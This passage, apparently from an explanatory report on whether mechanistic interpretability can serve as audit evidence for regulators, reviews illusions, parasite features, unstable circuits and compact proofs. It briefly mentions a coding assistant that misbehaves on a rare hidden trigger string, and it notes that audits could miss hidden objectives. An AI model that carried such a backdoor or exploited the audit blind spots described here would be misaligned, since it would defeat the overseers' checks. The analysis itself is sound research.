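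The second task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a coin to", where the right answer is "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names, and swapping it should change the answer to the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested open language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million weights. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 1.00 on randomly initialised models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so they do not meet the theorem's fifth assumption.

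The largest model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. An eight-layer map gave it a nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before training began, so an auditor who saw only this score could not have told the trained model from an untrained one. The score for linear maps followed the model's real ability more closely and approached 1.00 only at the end of training. This seems to favour linear maps, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they cannot justify formally. Even with a linear map, the IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task itself.

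In the equality task, the search failed for the rival algorithm that only remembers the first object. Its score stayed at about 0.50 with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. Further experiments suggested that the reversible network was too small to find it.

Sutter and colleagues also state that the theorem does not guarantee that the map can be learned from limited data, or that a learned map will generalise to unseen inputs. It guarantees a perfect map for someone with complete information about the network and its activations, which they call a form of extreme overfitting. Their trained maps worked on held-out sentences that used names seen in training, but IIA was low when the test sentences used new names.

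It matters how an auditor splits the data, because these maps would have passed a test on randomly held-out sentences but failed one on held-out names. For a credit model, the equivalent of holding out names would be to fit the map on some employers and regions and test it on others. Wu and colleagues did something similar in their transfer test on price ranges.

### Which maps to allow

An auditor could avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps, but would then miss a real mechanism if the network stored one of its variables in a form that no linear map can isolate. An unrestricted map can find a mechanism that isn't there, and nobody has a principled rule for choosing between the two kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers had much the same argument about probes several years earlier, because a complex probe can learn a property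 that the network does not use. They proposed various ways to penalise complexity but never agreed on one.

The main reply is *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). It notes that philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept the new theorem and are willing to say that the network "implements" the algorithm in a minimal sense, since anyone who has the map can use it to control the network's answers. But they deny that every such implementation explains how the network behaves.

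One of their examples is a small circuit for the equality task. It computes *L*, separately computes the final answer directly from the four objects, and outputs that answer without using *L*. Nothing in the circuit computes *R*, but *R* can easily be recovered because it is true exactly when *L* equals the answer. An investigator can therefore redescribe the circuit as one that computes *L* and *R* and compares them. To "change *L*" under this description, the investigator must also overwrite the stored answer, so the swap produces the predicted output only because the investigator wrote it in.

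They argue that a good explanation, unlike this one, predicts behaviour that nobody has observed yet. If a child really compares *L* with *R*, a child who passes the test with shapes and faces should also pass with arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. The same should be true of a network if the algorithm uses forms of storage native to the network. An artificial map gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how well a model would do on new versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

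They also use this reasoning to partly defend linear maps. Information that a linear map can extract is probably easy for later parts of the network to read, so the network is more likely to use it. Researchers have also used linear maps to find variables in many tasks, from arithmetic to grammar. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored such a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. They expect the right restriction to depend on the kind of system and task.

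The reply is persuasive about explanation, but it gives an auditor more to do. A developer would have to justify its choice of map for the claim and then show that the algorithm predicts behaviour on new kinds of input. That is feasible for a claim about how a model compares prices, but much harder for a claim that the model has no hidden objective, because nobody knows how to sample the inputs that matter.

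### Illusions from linear maps

Linear maps can also produce false findings. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described the first well-known case, which it calls an interpretability illusion. The illusion needs two directions in the activations. A "disconnected" direction differs between the source and the base, but no later part of the network uses it. A "dormant" direction can change the output, but has the same value on both inputs. Swapping the activations along either direction alone doesn't change the output, but swapping them along the diagonal between the two does.

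For example, suppose the disconnected direction reads +1 on the source and −1 on the base, and the dormant direction reads 0 on both. The diagonal is

*v* = (*disconnected* + *dormant*)/√2.

The reading along *v* is 1/√2 in the source and −1/√2 in the base, so the swap adds √2 × *v* to the base's activations, which is one unit in each of the two directions. The disconnected reading goes from −1 to 0, which has no effect, and the dormant reading goes from 0 to 1, which changes the output. The network does not use this route in normal operation, although the researcher seems to have moved a variable from one run to the other.

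Makelov and colleagues showed that DAS finds such directions in practice. In the name-completion task, DAS found a direction that seemed to encode the position of the names, but in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the model's answer. They also found a genuine direction for the same information elsewhere in the model and confirmed it with further experiments on the mechanism. An auditor can check for dormant directions by replacing all of a component's activations. This leaves the dormant direction unchanged, so the auditor should be suspicious if a swap works on one direction but not on the whole component.

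In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that using an unread direction does not make a finding false, according to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). A network may store a real variable along a direction that later layers read only in part, so swapping that variable will always include some movement that has no effect. This is a fair objection to treating every such case as an illusion, but it doesn't help an auditor decide which cases are genuine. *Parasite Features* also describes a wider class of false findings that do not depend on unread directions.

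### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* uses as its main example a deliberately absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so that "the woman next to the counter" would continue with "are". In English, the verb depends on the subject's number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", and not on its gender. A competent language model does not follow the absurd rule, and a sound method should not find it.

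An alignment method can find a variable even in a model that doesn't use it. Suppose we add one neuron to such a model. The neuron outputs −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can combine the two directions into one variable. Copying that variable's value from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man then pushes the verb towards the plural. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It can occur in real models without the extra neuron, because they already contain directions that separate subjects by gender.

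Their theorem gives conditions under which an invertible linear map can always make such a link. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, another must steer the output, and the two must not be parallel. The groups must also be compact and far enough apart. Suppose the model writes a singular verb when the value along the steering direction is below −1 and a plural verb when it is above +1, and that ordinary sentences have values between −2.0 and −1.6. Along the gender direction, feminine subjects have values above +2.5 and masculine subjects have values below −2.5, and subjects of the same gender differ by at most 0.5. For each unit of difference along the gender direction, the map adds *m* units along the steering direction.

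A swap from a feminine source to a masculine base covers a gender difference of more than 5 units. It has to move the base from as low as −2.0 to above +1, a distance of 3, so *m* must be at least 3/5 = 0.6. A swap between two masculine subjects must not carry the base from −1.6 past −1, so *m* must be below 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Any value in between does both. In general, a suitable *m* exists when

(*a* + *t*)/(2*d*) < *g*/*w*,

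where *a* is the largest reading on the steering direction, ignoring its sign, *t* is the steering threshold (here 1), *d* is the threshold that separates the groups (2.5), *g* is the smallest distance between an ordinary reading and the steering threshold (0.6), and *w* is the widest spread within a group (0.5). A perfect IIA also requires the model to give the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes. That is true of the addition test below but not of the gender rule.

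Standard DAS uses rotations, which cannot amplify a difference in this way. A second theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions, including that *d* must be larger than *a* + *t*. It would not apply to the example, where *d* is 2.5 and *a* + *t* is 3. Even so, in GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation made the absurd verb about twelve times more likely relative to the normal one, and a more flexible linear map did no better.

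### The carry in two-digit addition

Nobody would submit the gender rule to a regulator, so Sutter and colleagues also tested the carry in two-digit addition, a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 percent accuracy. If it uses a carry, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change its answer from 91 to 81.

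Rotations had failed to find this variable. Sutter and colleagues allowed slightly more flexibility by following a rotation with a linear stretch of only two coordinates. They trained this map on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 others. At layer 20, at least 96.6 percent of the swaps gave the predicted answer, which by the usual standard meant they had found the carry.

They then removed the two-dimensional subspace they had found with the map, and the model still added with 98.8 percent accuracy. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.12 percent on average over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13 points. Removing the supposed carry therefore left accuracy only about 0.3 points lower than removing a random subspace, a far smaller difference than one would expect if addition depended on it. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so Sutter and colleagues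 treat this as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not use the subspace.

In another test, which is harder to explain away, the same kind of map was trained to make the carry change the answer by 1, 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. Every version succeeded on at least 96.6 percent of swaps, yet nobody thinks that Llama adds 7 when the units digits carry. The success of the version with 10 is therefore no evidence that the model uses a carry, though the model may still store one in a non-linear form.

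They also looked at where ordinary inputs lie in the two-dimensional space. For genuine subject-verb agreement, inputs with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and inputs with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural ones. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

An auditor could ask for all three checks: remove the variable, train the map on a deliberately false rule, and plot the inputs against the outputs. The false rule is probably the most useful because it provides a null baseline for the map itself. If a developer's method finds a nonsensical variable as easily as the one in the developer's filing, the score for the filed variable is weak evidence. Researchers often use an untrained network as a control, but it might not reveal this problem because parasite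 features depend on directions that the model has learned.

### More than one explanation can pass

The developer's match between network and algorithm may also be genuine but not unique. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several different parts of it. Statisticians call an explanation non-identifiable when the available evidence cannot distinguish it from its rivals.

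Non-identifiability means that more than one explanation fits the test results, whereas with parasite features the match itself is false. Suppose a lender's model seems to compute whether an applicant's income is above a threshold, but a second analyst finds that it computes whether the applicant's tax is above a threshold. If tax rises with income for every applicant in the test, both explanations predict the same output for every swap, and more swaps of the same kind will not separate them. Their predictions could still differ for applicants who pay tax abroad. An auditor who has to check the "general logic" of the system would need to know whether the developer looked for rival explanations like these and which inputs would distinguish them.

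Some differences between explanations are harmless because they only change labels, such as whether *L* records that two objects match or that they differ. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) identifies which changes are safe when each concept occupies its own block of coordinates. Analysts may rewrite the coordinates inside a block in any reversible way and move coordinates to new positions, as long as they keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept. These changes preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks, and any other change breaks at least one.

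One of their examples has two binary variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂. An analyst replaces *x*₁ with *y*₁, which is 1 when *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ and 0 when they are the same. This loses no information, but setting *x*₁ to 0 now means copying *x*₂ into *y*₁ instead of setting a variable to a fixed value. Two filings that look different may therefore be equivalent, but an auditor can confirm this only if the developers supply the translation between them.

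### Proofs that use a mechanism

Understanding how a network works can also help prove mathematically that it reaches a minimum accuracy, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

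The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. To find a shorter one, Gross and colleagues first worked out the mechanism. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower number, so the largest number dominates, and it then copies that number to the output. Because the order of the numbers hardly matters, the proof can assume the worst about it and check only sequences with at most three different numbers.

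The proof sets whatever the explanation leaves out to its most harmful possible value. An ordinary ablation uses zeros or typical values, which can be misleading if those values happen to favor the explanation. Because the proof assumes the worst case, a poor explanation makes the guarantee weaker but cannot make it false. None of the scores discussed above has this property. An auditor with access to the weights could also rerun the calculation without trusting the developer's account of the mechanism.

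| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Separate the network's main paths and ignore order | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention and direct paths | about 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first, but its guarantee is looser. It allows for errors on 4.7 percent of inputs, when the true rate is about 0.08 percent. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism. They also found suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

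These proofs need a precise statement of what the network should do, and "has no hidden objective" is much harder to specify than "returns the largest number." A guarantee about average accuracy would also be weak evidence against rare triggers. The coding assistant that misbehaves on a single twelve-letter string could have a proven accuracy of 99.9999 percent on random strings and still contain the fault. A proof would have to cover every input to rule it out.

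The greatest practical obstacle to a proof is the part of the network that nobody can explain. If ten components each have an unexplained error of up to one unit, and the errors are independent, they will typically add up to about three units. A proof has to allow for at least ten units, and more if later components amplify earlier errors. Gross and colleagues found that this could make a guarantee worthless even when the measured errors were small.

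*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation of a network and lists later work that develops the method, including a study by Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Gross and colleagues' own networks had one layer and about 8,300 weights. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and about a million times as many weights, and unexplained errors could build up with each layer.

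## Whether two analysts reach the same finding

Internal evidence is of little use to a regulator if it depends on who did the analysis. Two competent analysts studying the same model should reach compatible findings, and if they don't, the regulator needs a way to tell which to rely on. Researchers have run into this problem even with tiny networks whose task they understood completely.

### Two accounts of one network

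The networks learned to combine permutations, or reorderings of a set of objects. Given two reorderings of five objects, a network had to name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Two peer-reviewed papers reached different conclusions about how such networks do this. Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues concluded in 2024 that each neuron responds to whether the answer belongs to a particular set, such as the reorderings that move the second object to fourth place, and that the network finds the answer by elimination.

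Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts were partly right. The neurons in every network they examined had the properties both teams had reported, but neither team had worked out how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Both teams had missed a small set of vectors that the matrices only swap with one another, and neurons built from such a set show both patterns.

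Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and checked the explanations with compact proofs of minimum accuracy. Proofs based on the elimination account guaranteed no accuracy above zero for any network. Those based on the new account guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 networks, but gave no useful guarantee for about half. The researchers regard a failed proof as only weak evidence against an explanation, because the person who translates the explanation into a proof may be too cautious.

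Stander and colleagues supported their account with a series of interventions, but these did not settle the matter. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the account could not be true, the results still seemed to support it. Lan and colleagues use the case to argue for common auditing standards, saying that inconsistent methods made the two accounts impossible to compare. Wu and colleagues place more emphasis on what both accounts left out. Common standards would make experiments easier to compare, but they might not have revealed that omission.

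### One circuit, many scores

Analysts can also agree on a circuit and disagree about how well it reproduces the model's behavior. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the best-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, the one that completes sentences with the right name. In the original test, the circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Under other reasonable methods, the same circuit scored above 100 percent or below zero.

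An analyst who tests a circuit by ablation has to make at least six choices:

- how finely to divide the model into components
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
- what values to put in place of the original activations
- whether to do this at every word or only at some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

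Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. If the analyst overwrites activations with zeros, they destroy all the information the activations carried, so the circuit must include whatever makes the model predict a name next. If they use averages from similar sentences instead, the information that a name comes next survives, and the circuit only has to pick the right one. Both tests are legitimate, but they can lead to different circuits.

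Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the score. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one sentence and 1 point above it on another, and the circuit's margins are 3 points and 1.5 points. Averaging first and then dividing gives 2.25/2.5, or 90 percent. Dividing first and then averaging gives (0.75 + 1.5)/2, or 112.5 percent. Miller and colleagues got a higher score on the real circuit, too, when they divided first. They also found that scores varied widely between sentences, so a good average did not mean that the circuit matched the model on each one.

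*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example. Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that the discovery method did not select. In the largest model studied in the paper, this raised accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A faithfulness score is therefore close to meaningless in a filing that doesn't give the full method behind it.

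### Why circuits change with the data

Most automatic methods score every connection on each input, average the scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) studied how errors build up across these steps. It first measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small and found that the effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average. Researchers usually approximate these effects because exact measurements are slow. With a common approximation, the variation was often larger than the average.

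When a connection's score is averaged over 100 inputs, the average is uncertain by about 5 percent if the score's standard deviation is half the average, and by 10 percent if the two are equal. Connections whose average scores differ by less than this can easily swap ranks. If many of them are near the cutoff, small changes in the data can produce a rather different circuit.

Méloux and colleagues created 100 new datasets for each task by sampling the original inputs with replacement (bootstrapping), then searched for a circuit in each one. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of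 0.80.

Changing the method altered the circuits much more. In a version of Llama with a billion weights, one combination of settings produced a 28-connection circuit for a task about dates. Averaging the scores differently and using different replacement values produced a 10-connection circuit that shared only 3 connections with the first. These figures need some caution because many of the circuits were poor. On the name-completion task, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about 70 percent or more of inputs, and an analyst might have rejected them before asking whether they were stable.

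We would expect this kind of instability if several circuits explained the behaviour equally well, but Méloux and colleagues point out that noise and approximation errors could also produce it. Another possible cause is that the model handles different examples in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that the usual procedure can merge several mechanisms into a single circuit, and proposes grouping the examples before looking for circuits. If such mixtures are common, two analysts could disagree because their datasets contained the same kinds of example in different proportions.

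### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

A regulator would care more about the statement a provider bases on a list of connections than about the list itself. In August 2026, Mahale measured how often such statements change when the analysis is done differently. The study used GPT-2 Small and the name-completion task, and varied seven choices: how to score connections, what kind of ablation to use, where to take replacement values from, which metric to judge the circuit by, how strict a threshold to apply, how to word the prompts, and which random sample of prompts to use. Every option came from a published implementation.

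A specification is one complete set of choices. Mahale planned 18,480 specifications, but one of the scoring methods crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a provider might file under Annex IV, describing the circuit as mainly in the early, middle or late layers and as sparse, moderate or distributed in size.

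Mahale summarises the disagreement with two numbers. The flip rate is the share of pairs of specifications that give different statements, and the modal share is the share of specifications that give the commonest one. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and six say "early layers" and four say "late layers". There are 45 pairs of analysts, and 6 × 4 = 24 of those pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 24/45, or 0.53. The modal share is 0.60. In general,

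flip rate = 1 − Σ *n_c*(*n_c* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)],

where *N* is the number of specifications and *n_c* is the number that give statement *c*.

In the full study, the flip rate was 73.2 percent. It could not have exceeded 88.9 percent, because the program produced only nine different statements. The most common statement, at 41.1 percent, described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next, at 28.5 percent, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. A regulator could have received opposite accounts of where the same model does the same task, each backed by a published method.

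### The filing rule

Mahale proposes that a provider should list every defensible specification, run them all, and file the commonest statement only if

modal share ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the share of dissenting analyses that the regulator will tolerate. If α is 0.20, at least 80 percent of the analyses must agree. The ten analysts above would fail at 60 percent, and Mahale's own statements failed at 41.1 percent. Simpler statements did better but not well enough. The simplest, which Mahale designed for people affected by a decision and which had only two possible versions, reached 72.9 percent.

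The rule is attractive because the regulator does not have to decide which method is correct. But α is a tolerance for disagreement, which differs from an auditor's tolerance for error. Methods can agree and all be wrong, especially if they share a weakness. The rule also counts every specification equally, so a method with many variants has more influence than a better method with few. The result also depends on who writes the list, since a provider could leave out the analyses that disagree. A regulator or standards body would probably have to write it.

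### How much of the disagreement remains

An obvious remedy is to make all analysts use the same method. The table gives the flip rate when Mahale compared only specifications that had one thing in common.

| What the specifications had in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Source of replacement values | 70.9% |
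| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Scoring method | 70.2% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Of the seven choices, fixing the metric reduces disagreement most, but nearly 60 percent of pairs still disagree. Circuit size matters far more, and much of the headline figure therefore comes from comparing very small circuits with very large ones. Size isn't one of the seven choices, because the other settings determine it, but a standard could require analysts to report circuits of a given size.

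The remaining 27.1 percent is above the 20 percent limit that Mahale set in advance. It is also an average of very different cases. At the two largest sizes, 5,000 and 10,000 connections, every circuit of a given size produced the same statement, and so did circuits of random connections. For smaller circuits, between 34 and 58 percent of pairs disagreed on the full statement. An auditor should probably give more weight to the figures for smaller circuits, because a circuit explains very little if a random one of the same size produces the same statement.

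The discovered circuits do carry some information. When Mahale held circuit size fixed, 27.5 percent of pairs of discovered circuits disagreed, compared with 42.3 percent of pairs of random circuits. Without that control, random circuits disagreed less often than discovered ones (67.7 percent of pairs against 73.2 percent), but only because large random circuits all give the same statement.

Another weakness is that Mahale discarded the 52.3 percent of specifications in which no circuit met the threshold. This removed 0.3 percent of the specifications that used comprehensiveness and 77.9 percent of those that used sufficiency, so comprehensiveness accounted for a quarter of the planned analyses but 52 percent of those that remained. An analyst whose method found nothing would presumably try other settings, so the remaining specifications may not resemble what analysts would file.

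Mahale also left out some defensible methods because the software did not include them, and so calls the flip rate a lower bound. But adding those methods would lower the rate if they usually gave the most common statement.

The study has one author and covers one small model and one task, although Mahale published the code and registered the plan before the main run. Mahale also planned a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, and set the criteria for success in advance. That replication had not yet run as of the paper's date, 12 August 2026. For now, the study is better evidence that regulators should ask for a flip rate than of what that rate would be for a commercial model.

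### When different circuits do the same thing

Two analysts might also pick different connections and still describe the same computation. If a model has several routes to an answer, a method that looks for the smallest circuit will leave some out, and small differences in the data can determine which. Bayat Makou and colleagues found good evidence that this happens.

They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and should answer D. They varied how common the words were, kept the task and discovery method the same, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. In the largest model, circuits found with common and rare words had an average overlap of only 0.37. Circuits found with fresh samples of equally common words overlapped hardly more, at 0.39.

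The circuits nevertheless behaved alike. Connections found only in the circuit for one group of words improved accuracy on the other groups 81 to 97 percent as much as on that group. In the four larger models, swapping activations between groups also gave the predicted answer at least 94 percent of the time. In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, the circuits also differed but performed similarly.

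These results would mean little if the tests could not detect a real difference. To check that they could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. They used ablations to confirm that six of the networks relied on different components for each rule. In all six, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

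Mahale responds to this objection that the GPT-2 circuits behaved differently. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of examples, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the analysts would have found different mechanisms, rather than describing one mechanism in different words.

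That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Two circuits could carry out the same computation imperfectly but make mistakes on different examples, which would put kappa near zero. High raw agreement doesn't show that two circuits carry out the same computation, either. Bayat Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78 to 93 percent, but two circuits that are each right on 90 percent of examples would agree on 82 percent of them even if their errors were unrelated. Their transfer and swapping tests are more persuasive, whereas Mahale's answer relies only on right-or-wrong verdicts.

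The two studies may also be compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs and used one main method, while Mahale varied the method too. Mahale's methods mostly rely on fast approximations of each connection's effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried one of these approximations on the four larger Pythia models, and with circuits the same size as their own, it recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy. Some of the disagreement Mahale found could therefore come from circuits that perform badly. Accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 percent depending on circuit size, so it would be sensible to add a minimum accuracy to the filing rule.

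Bayat Makou and colleagues claim only that differences between circuits are not enough to show different mechanisms, which leaves open that some differences matter. An auditor who receives two conflicting circuits could test each on the inputs used to find the other. If both work equally well, the provider could still file a statement about what the model computes, but it should not claim that the computation happens only in the early layers.

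### Keeping what recurs, and testing the rest

An analyst can also run the search several times and keep the connections that recur. *CIRCUS* (2026) counts how often each connection appears across a range of settings, and uses the counts to separate a stable core from connections that depend on the settings and from noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections found in most of them. The analyst must still decide how often a connection has to recur to be kept. In the largest model Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, the connections common to all five sets of inputs recovered 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy, while those common to at least three recovered nearly all of it.

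Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit as a whole stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Their own average was 0.56. A circuit that fails this test could still be one of several that work equally well, so the threshold makes more sense for claims about location than for claims about function.

A method can find the same bad circuit every time, so stability does not show that a circuit is good. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) develops statistical tests of circuit quality. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. The independence test removes the circuit and checks that the performance of the rest of the model no longer tracks the full model's. The minimality test removes each of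 the circuit's connections in turn and compares the effect with that of removing a connection from a random path added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six published circuits.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits that engineers built into small networks | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern, in a small network | fail | pass | pass |
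| Completing code documentation, in a small network | fail | fail | pass |
| Choosing the right name, in GPT-2 Small | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 Small | fail | fail | fail |

The two GPT-2 circuits matched the model more closely than random circuits did, even random circuits with 90 percent as many connections as the whole model. But they were larger than necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the circuit for years, and about a fifth from the circuit for names, with little effect on how closely the circuits matched the model.

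An auditor would have to treat a pass with caution, because in each of these tests a circuit passes unless the data show a fault. A developer can therefore improve its chances by testing on less data. Suppose a circuit outperforms the full model on 2 examples out of 10. The equivalence test allows a true rate as low as 40 percent, and a circuit with that rate would outperform the model on 2 or fewer of 10 examples about 17 percent of the time, so the circuit passes. If it outperforms the model on 20 examples out of 100, it clearly fails, although the proportion is the same. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests pass a circuit they should reject, which is the error rate an auditor most needs to know. A regulator could reverse the burden of proof by requiring the developer to show that the difference between circuit and model is below a stated limit,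 so that too little data would count against the developer.

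## Tests on models whose inner workings are known

Researchers need to know the right answer in advance to count how often a method for inspecting a model's internals passes a faulty model or flags a sound one. Some build networks around a circuit they designed. Others train a property into a model and see whether someone else can find it.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, lets researchers compare interpretability methods on the same models and data. Its tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects or school science, and naming the country, continent or language of a city. The four models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B.

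*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest on the benchmark. Entrants uploaded their results, and the organisers scored them on private test data. In the name task, the private sentences use names that never appear in the public data. This guards against the overfitting that Sutter and colleagues found when they tested their maps on new names.

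The benchmark has one track for circuits and another for variables. In the circuit track, entrants submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model's connections. The organisers measure circuit faithfulness at each size and summarise the results with two scores:

CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*k*) d*k*

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

where *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share *k* of the connections. A high CPR is good, and so is a low CMD. Suppose faithfulness is 0.5 at half the sizes and 1.5 at the other half. CPR is then 1.0, exactly what circuits that matched the model perfectly would score, but CMD is 0.5 instead of 0. A faithfulness above 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does. An auditor who wants to know what the model actually does should therefore look at CMD.

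On the name task in GPT-2 Small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, the best existing methods 0.03, and the best entries 0.02. Averaging the scores of several methods gave the highest CPR, 2.43, compared with 2.30 for the best existing method. One entry, which discarded connections whose effects varied between examples, had some of the best CMD scores, but its CMD on multiple-choice questions in Llama was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for an older method. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

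Three papers from 2026 show the same pattern. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested relevance patching, which had the best CMD on three Llama tasks and the second best on the other two. *When Attribution Patching Lies* corrects a common approximation, and the corrected version beat the older ones on both metrics in five of six settings. *Slaying the Hydra* compared two newer methods on twelve combinations of model and task. One method's values of 1 − CMD added up to 9.1 out of a perfect 12, and the other's to 1.0. The second method had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot.

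In the variable track, entrants supply an alignment map and a location, and the score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The table gives averages across layers for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Variable | Swapping the whole activation | DAS | Best 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Country of a city | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Language of a city | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
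| Position of the right answer | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Both methods entered in the track add non-linear functions to DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that such maps may find features that are not in the model, and call for more controls. On the carry, for example, DAS reached only 0.65 even at its best layer, whereas the map that Sutter and colleagues trained scored at least 0.966 on a variable that Llama apparently does not use. That map would presumably have ranked first on the leaderboard. Nobody knows for certain which variables these models contain, so the track can rank methods but cannot give their error rates.

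### Networks built around a circuit

According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. InterpBench, a collection of networks, avoids this problem by starting from the circuit. A researcher writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and a compiler turns the program into weights. Compiled weights look nothing like trained ones, so the researcher then trains a new network to perform the same computation, using interchange interventions to keep each step in its assigned place. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* applied this procedure to 30 more candidates, and only 8 passed its checks.

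MIB includes results on InterpBench, where a method scores well if it ranks the true connections above the rest. Random rankings scored 0.44, and the existing methods scored between 0.71 and 0.81. Even the best method therefore made a fair number of mistakes on a network designed to have a clear answer.

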